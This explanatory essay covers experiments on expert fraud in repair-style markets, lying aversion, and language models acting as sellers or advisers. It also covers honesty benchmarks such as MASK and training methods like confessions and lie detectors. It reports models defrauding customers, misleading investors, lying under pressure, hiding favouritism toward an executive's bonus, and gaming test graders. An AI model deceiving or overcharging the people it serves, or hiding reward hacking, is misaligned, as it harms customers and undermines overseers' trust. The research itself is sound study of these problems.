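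Experts in the laboratory had fewer ways to exploit insurance than the repair shops did, which may partly explain why the fall was only about 4 percentage points while repair bills rose 83%. The experimenters fixed the prices and the customer could see the treatment, so an expert could exploit insurance only by choosing a different treatment. In the repair shops, 70% of the increase came from working time, which the customer couldn't see. Prices mattered more than insurance in the laboratory. Compared with equal-markup prices, experts were about 12 percentage points more likely to follow the test when the cheap treatment was more profitable, and about 8 points less likely when the expensive treatment was more profitable.

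Uncertainty also gives kind experts a reason to overtreat insured customers. Suppose that the cheap treatment sells for 60 points and the expensive one for 100, so both earn the expert 40. A test that is right 70% of the time says that a customer has a small problem. There is still a 22% chance that it is serious:

0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.22.

If the expert gives the cheap treatment, she can expect to pay 11 points in compensation, and the customer can expect to lose 22 points even after being compensated. The expensive treatment removes both risks but costs an uninsured customer an extra 40 points, so he is 18 points better off with the cheap one. An insured customer pays nothing extra and is 22 points better off with the expensive treatment, so a kinder expert is more inclined to give it to him.

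*Serving Consumers in an Uncertain World* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives this explanation in words. The expert needn't deceive her customer, because he would welcome the extra treatment. The insurer bears the cost, and eventually so do the people who pay premiums. Altruism towards the customer therefore encourages correct treatment when he pays his own bill, but can lead the expert to overtreat him when an insurer pays.

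The experiment didn't confirm this part of the theory. Balafoutas and colleagues measured each expert's concern for others beforehand, but this measure didn't reliably predict whether she followed the test, with or without insurance. They note that an expert who ignored an unreliable test may simply have disliked the risk of paying compensation.

In a third version, experts chose how accurate a test to buy, and more prosocial experts chose more accurate ones. Insurance made experts less thorough, with 21% buying no information about insured customers, compared with 16% for uninsured ones. Insurance still raised the total gains from the market, because insured customers traded more often and the benefit of that extra trade outweighed the loss from worse treatment.

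### The liar's gain and the victim's loss

People who are more willing to overcharge an insurer than a customer may be weighing the harm a lie does as well as what they gain from it. Gneezy's *Deception* (2005) varied harm and gain separately. One person, the sender, saw how much two options would pay her and a stranger. The stranger chose between them without seeing the amounts, after the sender told him, truthfully or not, which would earn him more. Most strangers followed the advice, and most senders expected them to.

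Gneezy also ran a version without messages, in which a different group chose directly between the same amounts. The last column below shows the lying rate divided by the share of that group who chose the selfish option.

| Liar's gain | Victim's loss | Senders who lied | People who chose the selfish option directly | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% | 0.55 |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% | 0.40 |
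| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% | 0.58 |

Raising the victim's loss from $1 to $10 halved the lying rate, although the liar gained no less. An aversion to lying that depends only on the lie can't explain this drop. But raising both the gain and the loss from $1 to $10 made lying more common. Altruism alone doesn't predict that increase, because an expert who values a stranger's money at half her own should make the same choice at either amount. The results make sense if people have both motives and lie when the gain, minus their concern for the victim's loss, exceeds their aversion to lying.

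People were less willing to get an outcome by lying than by choosing it directly, at every level of stakes. This supports the idea that many people's aversion to lying goes beyond kindness.

Hurkens and Kartik (2009), in *Would I Lie to You?*, proposed a simpler explanation, that some people may never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result. If so, the ratio in the last column should be about the same in every row, and its variation between 0.40 and 0.58 is small enough to be chance. On this reading, around half of the people who wanted the selfish outcome would lie to get it, and the stakes changed only how many wanted it.

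Making cheating more profitable won't reduce the number of honest experts if they would never lie for any gain, but it eventually will if their aversion to lying, though strong, has a limit. Experiments with stakes of up to $10 can't show which is true of a surgeon deciding whether to recommend an operation worth thousands.

### Competition and lower prices

Competition can lower prices without changing what an expert gains by cheating. In the students' market without checks, competition pushed the average high price below the cost of the expensive treatment. Undertreatment became more common, even though it saved the expert no more than before.

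The price should affect whether an inequality-averse expert cheats, but not whether an altruist does. At the average price without competition, 7.28, an expert who treats a serious problem correctly earns 1.28 points and her customer gains 2.72. At the average price with competition, 5.73, she loses 0.27 and he gains 4.27, so correct treatment leaves her well behind him. If she minds being ahead as much as being behind, Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies that she treats him correctly when her weight on inequality is above 0.36 at the higher price, or above 0.81 at the lower one. A lower price could therefore lead fair-minded experts to cheat, even though cheating pays no more than before.

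The evidence for this is mixed, because competition didn't increase undertreatment under verifiability. Competition also brought in many more customers. In the market without checks, the trade and undertreatment rates imply that about 11 of every 100 customers had a serious problem fixed when experts didn't compete, and about 10 when they did. The number who paid and were left with a serious problem rose from 12 to 27 with competition. The extra trade helped customers with small problems, who got a cure at a lower price.

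Studies of doctors disagree too. *How does market competition affect supplier-induced demand?* contrasts two studies of supplier-induced demand, which is treatment that patients would not want if they knew as much as the doctor. Xirasagar and Lin found less of it in Taiwan where a specialty had more physicians, and thought doctors were competing on quality. Ikegami and colleagues found that Japanese hospitals performed more MRI scans when more nearby hospitals had scanners, because they had to recover the cost of the machines. More competitors may encourage better service when patients can recognise it, but they can also leave each expert with fewer customers to cover her fixed costs.

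These studies measure how existing experts behave. Over a longer period, competition could also change who stays in the market, since experts who save money by cheating can survive low prices more easily.

### Letting somebody else tell the lie

Some people will let another person or a machine tell a lie that they wouldn't tell themselves. Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*. In several of their experiments, participants saw a die roll and were paid more for reporting a higher number, even if the report was false.

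About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a machine. Those who had to write explicit rules for what the machine should report for each roll were honest about 75% of the time. Among those who only set a goal, by moving a dial between accuracy and profit, 12 to 16% chose honest reporting.

The money was the same in each case, so a selfish person would have cheated equally in all of them. The cases differed in how closely the participant's own act resembled a lie. Writing "report a six when the die shows a two" spells out the false statement, whereas turning a dial towards profit lets the participant leave the details to the machine without saying anything false. This fits the earlier suggestion that students overcharged so often partly because picking a price didn't feel like lying.

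Vague instructions also make it harder to know what people intended. Some participants who chose profit may have seen it as a permitted setting, much as an investor might ask for higher returns without wanting fraud. Vague delegation is attractive partly because this uncertainty lets people avoid deciding whether they are asking for a lie.

A garage owner can delegate dishonesty without a machine by giving each mechanic a monthly sales target and never asking how she meets it. But a mechanic may refuse to invent repairs. Köbis and colleagues found that people acting on others' behalf were less willing than language models to carry out fully dishonest instructions, so delegating to a machine can remove a person who might have refused. It therefore matters how a language model behaves when an expert puts it in charge of her customers.

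### Adding and removing checks

A check that offends honest experts can still be worth having. How much it costs depends on what they can do once they stop trying to be honest. Take the game at prices of 6 and 8, and suppose that prices and trade stay the same when a check comes in:

- Verifiability stops a selfish expert from charging 8 for the cheap treatment, which saves her average customer 2 points. If an honest expert gives up and starts undertreating like the selfish ones, her average customer loses 4.
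- Liability forces a selfish expert to fix serious problems, which is worth 5 points to her average customer. An honest expert who gives up can only overcharge, which costs her average customer 1.

If λ is the share of experts who are honest, verifiability leaves customers worse off when more than (1 − λ)/(2λ) of those honest experts stop being honest. This threshold is 21% when 70% of experts are honest, as among Erlei's online experts, and 75% when 40% are. If less than a third are honest, verifiability helps customers even if all of them stop. Liability can harm customers in this way only if more than five sixths of experts are honest. Weak checks such as verifiability are therefore riskiest in markets where most experts are already honest, while strong checks such as liability rarely do harm by discouraging honesty.

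Nobody knows how many honest experts would behave less honestly if they were checked in a real market. Fewer students treated everyone correctly when treatment was verifiable than when there were no checks, as the theory of hidden costs of control would predict. But the groups were small, and verifiability was a rule that applied to everybody, which is the kind of control people seem to mind least.

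When a check has made people less honest, removing it may not reverse the effect. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have come to see lateness as a service they could buy, and kept seeing it that way once it was free.

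Removing a check also shows how many people were honest only because of it. Under liability every expert fixes the customer's problem, so nobody can tell which ones would do so anyway. A regulator who relies on an incentive-only model would overestimate the damage from removing liability, because some experts would still fix serious problems. The regulator would also see no risk that adding a weak check could reduce honesty, because the model assumes all experts are selfish.

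## Language models in the expert's role

Erlei's main experiments put language models in the expert's role, under the same rules as the online market where 70% of experts did not cheat anyone. He used that market as a benchmark.

An expert without a customer earns nothing in these markets, instead of the 1.6 points she got in the original game, which changes the incentive-only model's prediction. She will now accept any price above the 2 points that the cheap treatment costs her. With no checks, competition pushes the high price down to 3, the lowest whole number that leaves a profit. Trading is then worth 5 − 3 = 2 points to the customer, more than the 1.6 he gets by staying out. The model therefore predicts that selfish experts will serve everyone at a high price of 3 and leave every serious problem unsolved.

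Under verifiability, they should post equal-markup prices of 3 and 7 and treat everyone correctly. Under liability, they should charge everyone 5. In both cases the customer averages 5 points and the expert averages 1.

### One model with four objectives

Erlei used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. He had also tried GPT-4o and several Llama models, but they had trouble following the game. Copies of Claude played both experts and customers, in 40 markets for each combination of rules and objective. In the instructions, Erlei called the roles "Player A" and "Player B". He also reminded the experts that there was only one round and, in markets without liability, that they had no legal obligation to solve the customer's problem.

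The prompt then either gave the expert one of three objectives or left the objective blank. The self-interested expert had to maximise its own payoff, the efficiency-loving expert had to maximise the total payoff of both players, and the inequality-averse expert had to care only about fairness between them.

| Objective in the prompt | No checks | Verifiability | Liability | Customer's average payoff under liability |
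|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dishonest | Dishonest | Dishonest | 3.0 |
| Self-interested | Dishonest | Dishonest | Dishonest | 3.0 |
| Inequality-averse | Honest | Undertreats about half the time | Honest | 3.9 |
| Efficiency-loving | Honest | Honest | Overcharges 92% of the time | 2.2 |

When the prompt gave Claude no objective, it cheated much as it did when told to be selfish. In markets without liability, no customer approached an expert. The language models playing customers always expected to be cheated, and prices were too high for anyone who expected that. They were wrong about the experts with social objectives, but they couldn't see which objective an expert had.

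Neither social objective is the same as honesty. An efficiency-loving expert has no reason to avoid overcharging, because overcharging only transfers money from the customer to the expert. Under liability, its customers did worse than the self-interested expert's customers, paying about 7.8 points on average instead of 7.

The inequality-averse expert's undertreatment is harder to explain because it is unfair to the customer, who loses money on a treatment that doesn't work while the expert makes a profit. Claude seems not to have worked out what its objective required, so a model told to care about fairness may not behave like a person who does.

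### Selling to people

Erlei then replaced the model customers with about 600 people. Claude always had the self-interested objective, so these markets don't show how it behaves by default. The prompt also told it that its choices affected real people and that it was earning money for a human expert. One version of the model had only the instructions, a second also had data from 300 model-only markets in its prompt, and a third had data from 300 decisions by human customers instead.

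With no checks, all three versions gave every customer the cheap treatment and charged the high price. Between 44% and 50% of customers approached a model, compared with 66% when the experts were human.

Customers were better off staying away. The version without data posted prices of 3 and 5, so a customer who approached it averaged 5 − 5 = 0 points instead of the 1.6 he would have had by staying away. The other two versions charged 7, and their customers lost 2 points on average. These markets produced 37 or 38% of the maximum possible income, compared with 61% in the human market. The experts still earned more than when people made the decisions, so they have a reason to use such a model even though it makes the market worse.

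Under verifiability, the version with human data posted equal-markup prices of 4 and 8. About two thirds of customers approached it, as many as approached human experts, and it gave all of them the cheap treatment. It gained nothing by this, since it earned 2 points from either treatment, but its average customer got 1 point instead of 4.

The case for equal-markup prices assumes that an indifferent expert treats customers correctly. Claude was instructed to consider only the expert's payoff, and it broke every tie against the customer. Liability doesn't depend on how the expert breaks ties, and under liability about 77% of customers approached an expert, whether the expert was a person or a model.

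### Choosing an objective and disclosing it

In the next experiment, human experts could let Claude set their prices and choose their treatments. Claude was always self-interested in one version, while experts could choose its objective in the other. A large majority of experts delegated in both versions, and more did so when they could choose the objective.

When experts had a choice, self-interest and efficiency were the most popular objectives, and 20% chose inequality aversion. A small majority therefore chose an objective that took the customer's payoff into account. People showed less consideration in the die-roll experiment by Köbis and colleagues, where few of those who set a goal for a machine chose honest reporting. The two choices aren't equivalent, though, because an expert can favour efficiency and still expect a good income.

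Erlei then showed the experts' prices to 610 customers. All of them could see which experts had delegated, but only some could see the model's objective. These were the results with no checks:

| Model's objective | Customers can see it | Customers who approached an expert | Share of maximum income | Customer's average payoff | Expert's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert chooses | Yes | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
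| Expert chooses | No | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always self-interested | Yes | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always self-interested | No | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Disclosing the models' objectives helped because prices were misleading. The self-interested model charged 3 and 5, while the models with social objectives charged 4 and 8. Disclosure reduced the share of customers choosing a self-interested model from 53% to 11% and raised the share choosing an efficiency-loving one from 20% to 58%. Customers of the cheaper model earned 0 points on average. An efficiency-loving model that treated a customer correctly would leave him with 4 points if it billed honestly, and 2 even if it always charged the high price.

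A visible objective can show customers that they will get the right treatment, provided they can trust it. Prices are less reliable because a selfish expert can copy them. In the experiment, customers could trust the objective because Erlei controlled what they saw. In a real market, experts would do best by running a self-interested model and hiding it, so they would all claim to use an efficiency-loving one. Somebody would have to check that experts were using the objective they displayed.

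The experts didn't know that customers might see their choice. If they had known, a purely selfish expert might have chosen the efficiency-loving objective to attract business. Her customers would still have benefited, because the model would have treated them correctly whatever her reasons for choosing it.

Disclosure can also reduce trust. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) found that a more transparent AI system seemed more open to users but could lose their trust by revealing that its goals competed with theirs. It concludes that designers should adjust transparency to the setting instead of maximising it. Erlei's customers also became warier when they learned that every model was self-interested, and approached an expert 56% of the time instead of 70%. But losing trust was good for them in this case, as their average payoff rose from 1.2 to 2.1 points.

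### GPT-5.1 and repeated rounds

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the model-only markets with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025. They used nearly the same prompts and ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of rules and objective.

The default and self-interested experts again cheated whenever they could. The two social objectives almost eliminated fraud, apart from some overtreatment by inequality-averse experts. Overcharging under liability seems to have fallen too, though Claude with the efficiency-loving prompt had earlier overcharged 92% of the time there. The efficiency-loving objective leaves an expert indifferent about the bill, so something other than the objective determines whether the model overcharges.

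The model customers responded more to price than to incentives. Under verifiability, the default expert charged 4 and 7 on average, which made the cheap treatment more profitable. Every customer accepted, although they could expect only 1 point. The self-interested expert posted equal-markup prices of 5 and 9, and nobody accepted. They were right to refuse, because this expert also gave everyone the cheap treatment, but the customers who accepted the default expert's offer had missed an equally clear warning.

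Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets, 15 for each combination. Prices fell over the first few rounds and most customers began to trade, but the default and self-interested experts kept cheating. The table compares these markets with the version of Dulleck and colleagues' student game that had competition, no checks and no way to recognise an expert.

| Experts | Customers who traded | Customers per active expert | Average price paid | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Customer's average payoff |
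|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 1.5 | 5.35 | 73% | 79% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 77% | 3.0 | 4.66 | 100% | 62% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.1, self-interested | 67% | 3.2 | 3.95 | 100% | 99% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.1, inequality-averse | 100% | 3.9 | 4.37 | 2% | 4% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1, efficiency-loving | 100% | 3.5 | 3.43 | 6% | 7% | 6.2 |

The 62% figure for overcharging is probably too low. The default experts whom customers chose posted an average low price of 1.42 and an average high price of 5.15, and almost always gave the cheap treatment. Customers paid 4.66 on average, so these experts must have charged the high price nearly 90% of the time.

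The students differed widely, but copies of one model with the same prompt behave much more alike, so their fraud rates are close to either 0 or 100%. In a market of such experts, the share of honest experts would depend less on individual character than on which models businesses use and how they prompt them.

Honesty reduced the model experts' earnings. The inequality-averse experts earned nothing on average while their customers got 5.6 points, which is odd for experts prompted to care only about fairness. The efficiency-loving experts lost 0.8 points per round because they charged less than their treatments cost. A business using either kind would soon have to change the prompt or shut down.

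Erlei and Meub report that the students' market achieved 13% of the possible gains from trade and the default model's market achieved 47%. These percentages have different baselines, because in a round without customers a student expert earned 1.6 points and a model earned nothing. Total income per round was almost the same, at 14.3 points in the students' market and 14.6 in the model's.

### What reputation did

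Being recognisable made the student experts more honest. In the competitive market without checks, undertreatment fell from 73% to 64% and overcharging from 79% to 62%. Among the models, undertreatment by default experts fell from almost 100% to 87%, while self-interested experts undertreated every customer who needed the expensive treatment, whether or not customers could recognise them. Cheating carried little risk of losing customers, who kept returning to experts who had cheated them as long as the price was low.

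Erlei and Meub also report that reputation reduced total income in the self-interested markets from 15.2 to 9.8 points per round and raised it in the default markets from 14.6 to 20.2. Self-interested experts gave everyone the cheap treatment with or without reputation, so a change in treatment can't explain the fall in income. With the cheap treatment, a trade creates 8 points if the problem is small and loses 2 if it is serious. The reported incomes therefore imply that about 69% of the customers who traded had small problems when experts were anonymous, but only 47% when experts were recognisable.

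Customers didn't know which problem they had, so reputation can't have changed the share of small problems. The difference in that share with and without reputation is also too large to be chance if the computer drew each customer's problem separately. Perhaps the simulations reused the same draws. If half of the problems had been small in both versions, income would have been about 10.1 points without reputation and 10.8 with it. The default markets have the same flaw, since the implied share of small problems is well above half in both and higher with reputation. The fraud rates are more reliable because they don't depend on how many customers had each problem.

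### Playing a dishonest character

Both studies told the models to "pretend like you are a participant", stay in character, find a strategy and plan ahead. A model that cheats under these instructions may be producing what it predicts a clever player would do, which would not show that the model itself is dishonest. The reminder that experts had no legal obligation to solve the customer's problem could easily have sounded like a hint to cheat.

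The instructions can't be the whole explanation, since the models with social objectives received the same ones and mostly treated customers correctly. But "find a strategy" doesn't specify a goal, and a model without an objective may reasonably take the goal to be winning the game. As far as Erlei describes the procedure, the human experts received no comparable instruction to stay in character. The wording may therefore explain part of the gap between the people, 70% of whom were honest, and the models, almost none of which were.

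Telling Claude that real people would gain or lose money didn't make it honest, but in those markets it was also explicitly told to maximise the expert's payoff. A better test would remove the instruction to play a character, describe an ordinary repair shop, leave the objective blank and use real customers. It would also give some human experts the same advice to plan a strategy.

Customers lose just as much even if the fraud is role-play. Businesses also give their models roles, and a prompt that describes a sales agent with monthly targets may have the same effect as one that describes a player. But if the role-play explanation is right, it would be wrong to conclude that these models would cheat a customer whenever it was profitable.

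The objectives also came from a sentence in the prompt, which an owner can delete. None of the four objectives was to be honest, so the experiments compare selfishness with two kinds of concern for payoffs but do not test honesty itself. Both models are old by late 2026. GPT-5.1 was a year newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and still cheated by default, but there seems to be no published replication with a later model.

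### Advice outside the game

Models look much better when they have nothing to gain from their advice. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) had seven leading models advise investors on legitimate, risky or fraudulent opportunities. Some of the investors had already decided to invest, and he expected the models to tell them what they wanted to hear, but the models did not. He reports that none of the models endorsed a fraudulent investment, whereas human advisers without special training did so 13 to 14% of the time.

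This shows that the models could recognise fraud and would warn people about it. It is weaker evidence about whether they would be honest when cheating pays, because a selfish adviser with no stake in the investment would also have had no reason to lie.

*Loyalty Capture* (2026) gave models information about somebody's bonus while they were preparing a business recommendation. In one trial, profits were $30,000 short of the target that determined a chief executive's bonus. In its reasoning, the model noted the shortfall and calculated that ending a research programme would save $75,000. Its recommendation justified the cut by citing sunk costs and better short-term returns. In other cases, models mentioned the bonus openly but treated it as a business reason rather than a conflict of interest. The paper doesn't claim that the models recognised a conflict and then hid it, and a single trial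 can't show how often this happens. Still, the model in that trial seems to have favoured somebody's private interest without being told to play a selfish character.

### A chatbot that promotes the worse fund

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), researchers at the University of Bayreuth, tested how much harm a model can do when its owner tells it what to sell. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, they asked people to choose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

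Each investor had already decided how much to pay in each period, and that amount determined which fund was better. For a payment of 50 units, fund A leaves (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 and fund B leaves (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7, before any rise or fall in the index. For a payment of 100, fund A leaves 89.2 and fund B 91.2. Fund A is better for payments up to 66 units, and fund B for payments of 67 or more. Both funds follow the same index, so the better one returns more whatever the market does. An investor who can't do this calculation has to rely on advice, and he can't tell from the result of his investment whether the advice was good.

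The adviser was a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, instructed to promote one of the funds, picked at random. In other versions, the adviser was a person who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular fund. Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Investors choosing the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Investors choosing the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
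|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated interest | 87% | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot, with the bank's interest disclosed | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80% | 49% |
| Financial adviser on commission | 82% | 38% |

When Greubel and colleagues asked the chatbot's model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so its bad advice wasn't due to incompetence. The advice also misled people who would otherwise have chosen well. Among investors who paid in at least 67 units, 88% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did so when the chatbot promoted the worse fund.

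People on commission were less effective than the bank's chatbot at selling either fund. They moved about 10 percentage points fewer investors towards the better fund and 14 points fewer towards the worse one. Some of them may have been unwilling to recommend the worse fund, but honesty can't explain the gap for the better one, so most of the difference is probably in persuasiveness. The results for professional advisers come from only 200 investors and are less certain.

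Disclosing the model's objective changed Erlei's market considerably, but disclosing the bank's interest made no detectable difference. Greubel and colleagues told investors that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus that depended on their choice, but not which choice would earn it. A suspicious investor didn't know which way to correct the advice and had no other adviser to turn to. Erlei's customers knew each model's objective and could choose a different model. They also saw only prices and objectives, with no chatbot trying to persuade them.

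Customers can give a model instructions too. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) used twelve models to repeat four experiments in which prompts had led models to recommend sponsored products. A user request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the effect in every model, but this remedy doesn't apply to harmful sponsored products.

A user has to know that such a request is worth making. Investors in the Bayreuth experiment could send the chatbot up to ten messages but most often sent one.

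## Training honesty into AI models, and what rewards do to it

The language models in Erlei's markets cheated unless the prompt gave them a social objective, and anyone who controls the prompt can remove that objective. Developers therefore try to train models to be honest without relying on the prompt. They need a way to measure honesty and a reward that favours honest answers over answers that only look good.

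A model is honest if it says what it believes and doesn't mislead, and accurate if what it believes is true. A model that believes people built the Great Wall of China mainly as a symbol, and says so, is mistaken but honest, like a mechanic misled by a faulty test. If it says so while believing otherwise, it is lying. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) criticizes developers for often confusing honesty with accuracy and reporting tests of factual knowledge as tests of honesty. Larger models know more facts, so they look more honest on such tests even if they aren't.

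### How MASK detects a lie

MASK is a set of 1,500 test cases, each about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. For each case a person wrote a "pressure prompt", which describes a situation where telling the truth would get in the way of something else. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers the pressure prompt once.
2. The model answers a neutral question about the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts it also answers two related questions. If its answers are consistent, they count as its belief.
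3. A second language model reads the answers and extracts what each one claims. A program then compares the claim made under pressure with the belief.

If the two differ, the model has lied. If the model avoids a clear claim or has no consistent belief, MASK records that separately.

The pressure takes several forms. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which ranks models on 500 private cases, gives these proportions:

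| Type of case | Share | What the model is under pressure to do |
|---|---|---|
| Facts supplied in the prompt | 27% | Give the user a false account of something its instructions state |
| Known facts | 20.6% | Misreport a well-documented fact |
| Continuations | 20.6% | Carry on a draft that already contains falsehoods |
| Disinformation | 12.4% | Write misinformation |
| Doubling down | 11% | Stand by a falsehood it has already told |
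| Fabricated statistics | 8.4% | Invent or change figures |

About half of the disinformation prompts ask for the falsehood outright, as do 15 to 25% of the others. A model that complies with these prompts deceives whoever later reads the press statement or grant proposal, not the person who asked for it. MASK is therefore closer to a garage owner telling a mechanic to invent repairs than to a mechanic cheating for her own profit. It mostly measures whether a model will refuse to lie for somebody else, and Köbis and colleagues found that language models refuse such requests less often than people do.

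Whether language models have beliefs is debatable. Ren and colleagues avoid the question by treating a belief as a stable answer given without pressure, and they find that larger models pass the consistency checks more often. This works as long as the neutral answer is sincere, but a model that told the same lie with and without pressure would count as honest. MASK also does not measure lies of omission.

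Two checks suggest that the test still has some validity. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic scoring 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier answers had been true, and its replies matched MASK's scoring in 83.6% of the clear cases.

### Scores since 2025

In the original results, from March 2025, lie rates for ten leading models ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. GPT-4o lied in 45% of cases. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases.

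The honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate, so evasive answers and cases where the model has no belief both raise it. Excluding them changes the original results a lot. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and was openly honest in at most 46%, it lied in at least 37% of the cases where it had a belief and took a clear position. In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader proposed a score that leaves out evasions, because evasion is neither clearly honest nor clearly dishonest. The reply was that an appendix reports a similar measure, which drops the cases without a belief but keeps the evasions, and that both measures are equally valid. A mechanic who won't say what is wrong with a car is better than one who lies, but the owner still doesn't know whether to pay for a repair.

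Later models score much higher. These are some of the honesty scores on Scale Labs' leaderboard, where "thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers:

| Model | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 87.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 82.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 57.3% |
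| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | 55.9% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 46.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 42.6% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 10 points higher with thinking. But OpenAI's o3-mini scored 50% at low reasoning effort, 49% at medium and 47% at high, so more reasoning doesn't reliably make models more honest.

The top score on Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard was 96.1% in September 2025 and 96.3% by late October 2026. Scores can't rise much further, and the automatic scoring disagrees with human labels often enough that a gap of three or four points near the top may mean very little. The test may also have become easier because contributors wrote the pressure prompts by trying them on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the cases exploit those models' weaknesses.

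Progress at Anthropic hasn't been steady either. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company introduced in 2026. On MASK, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.1%, both down from an earlier high, while Mythos Preview scored 95.4%. In a separate test, Mythos Preview rejected false premises in questions 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on a later system card, also describes honesty as improved.

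Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so size alone doesn't explain the gains. They conclude that honesty scores probably depend on how developers design and fine-tune their models, but a correlation across models from different companies can't show which design choices matter.

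The same researchers also offered each model hypothetical outcomes, some honest (returning a lost wallet with the cash still in it) and some dishonest (hiding a product defect to close a deal), and inferred from its choices how much it valued honesty. Models that valued honesty more lied less on MASK, with a correlation of about −0.5 or stronger, depending on how the researchers treated missing beliefs. This fits the idea that models differ in their aversion to lying and that a strong enough reason to lie can outweigh it.

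### From a written standard to a reward

In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude practically never to tell lies, even white lies, or actively deceive. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to mislead users, either by making false statements or by withholding information that would change the user's understanding. Both standards are stricter than MASK, on which a model can score well by leaving things out.

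A written standard has no effect on a model until the developer uses it to train the model. The developer can produce example answers that meet the standard and train the model to imitate them. The developer can also have a person or a second model compare two answers and choose the one that fits the standard better. Training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely.

A standard that forbids deception gives the judge something to look for but doesn't make it easier to detect. A judge who can't check an answer may still reward one that is wrong but confident.

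It is also hard to tell how much effect any particular document has. Claude Sonnet 4 had scored 95% on MASK by September 2025, before the current constitution existed. Anthropic had used earlier written principles, and developers change many other things between models.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic took models that lied in various test settings and fine-tuned them on general examples of answers that avoid deception. This kind of training has no score to exploit, since the model learns to imitate the examples, and whoever chose them decided what counted as honest. The researchers then measured how often the models still lied in the original settings. Honesty fine-tuning was among the most effective methods they tried, along with prompts that encouraged honesty, but it didn't stop all the lying.

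Ren and colleagues tried a method that doesn't need anyone to judge an answer. They ran a model on the same input twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest, and recorded its activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction that stands for honesty. They then trained small additions to the network to move its ordinary activations that way. If Act(x) is the activation for an input x and v is the difference, the target is

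Act(x) + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push. The training penalised the model for its distance from this target.

On MASK, this raised the honesty scores of the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 by 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively. Simply adding an instruction to be honest raised them by 12.2 and 8.8 points. These are small models from 2023, and neither method came close to eliminating lies. The first method is attractive because it doesn't involve a rater whom the model could learn to impress. But it assumes that the model's activations under a "be honest" instruction represent honesty, and they might partly represent something like caution or formality.

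### Paying separately for a confession

A model that admits a mistake usually risks a lower reward, so ordinary training can teach it to hide mistakes. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced "confessions", a method meant to remove that risk. After its main answer, the model writes a second report on whether it followed its instructions. Another model judges this report only on its honesty, and the verdict doesn't affect the reward for the main answer.

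Suppose a model can earn 10 points by tricking the tests that grade its program, or 4 by making an honest attempt. If it lost the 10 points by admitting the trick, it would score higher by keeping quiet. If an accurate report instead earns a separate reward of 1 point, the model can keep the 10 points and get an eleventh by admitting what it did. The separate reward removes the incentive to hide the trick but not the incentive to use it. A garage could do the same by letting a mechanic keep the profit from selling an unnecessary cooler and paying her a little more to report it truthfully to an inspector. The customer benefits only if somebody reads the report and acts on it.

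The judge of the confession can also be fooled. If the judge can't tell a true report from a false one, both earn the same reward, and the model is in the position of an expert at equal-markup prices. OpenAI argues that confessing will usually be easier than inventing a coherent cover story. That is plausible, and it is a weaker assumption than general honesty, but it is still an assumption about what a model does when it has nothing to gain either way. In most of OpenAI's tests, a model that had broken its instructions usually admitted it.

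### A lie detector that helps the raters

Developers can also try to make raters harder to fool. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, consider two kinds of rater. Cheap raters don't notice deception and prefer deceptive answers to truthful ones, while expensive raters notice it and prefer the truth. The developer has expensive raters label 5% of the examples and uses these labels to train a lie detector. Cheap raters handle the rest, with an expensive rater reviewing any answer the detector flags.

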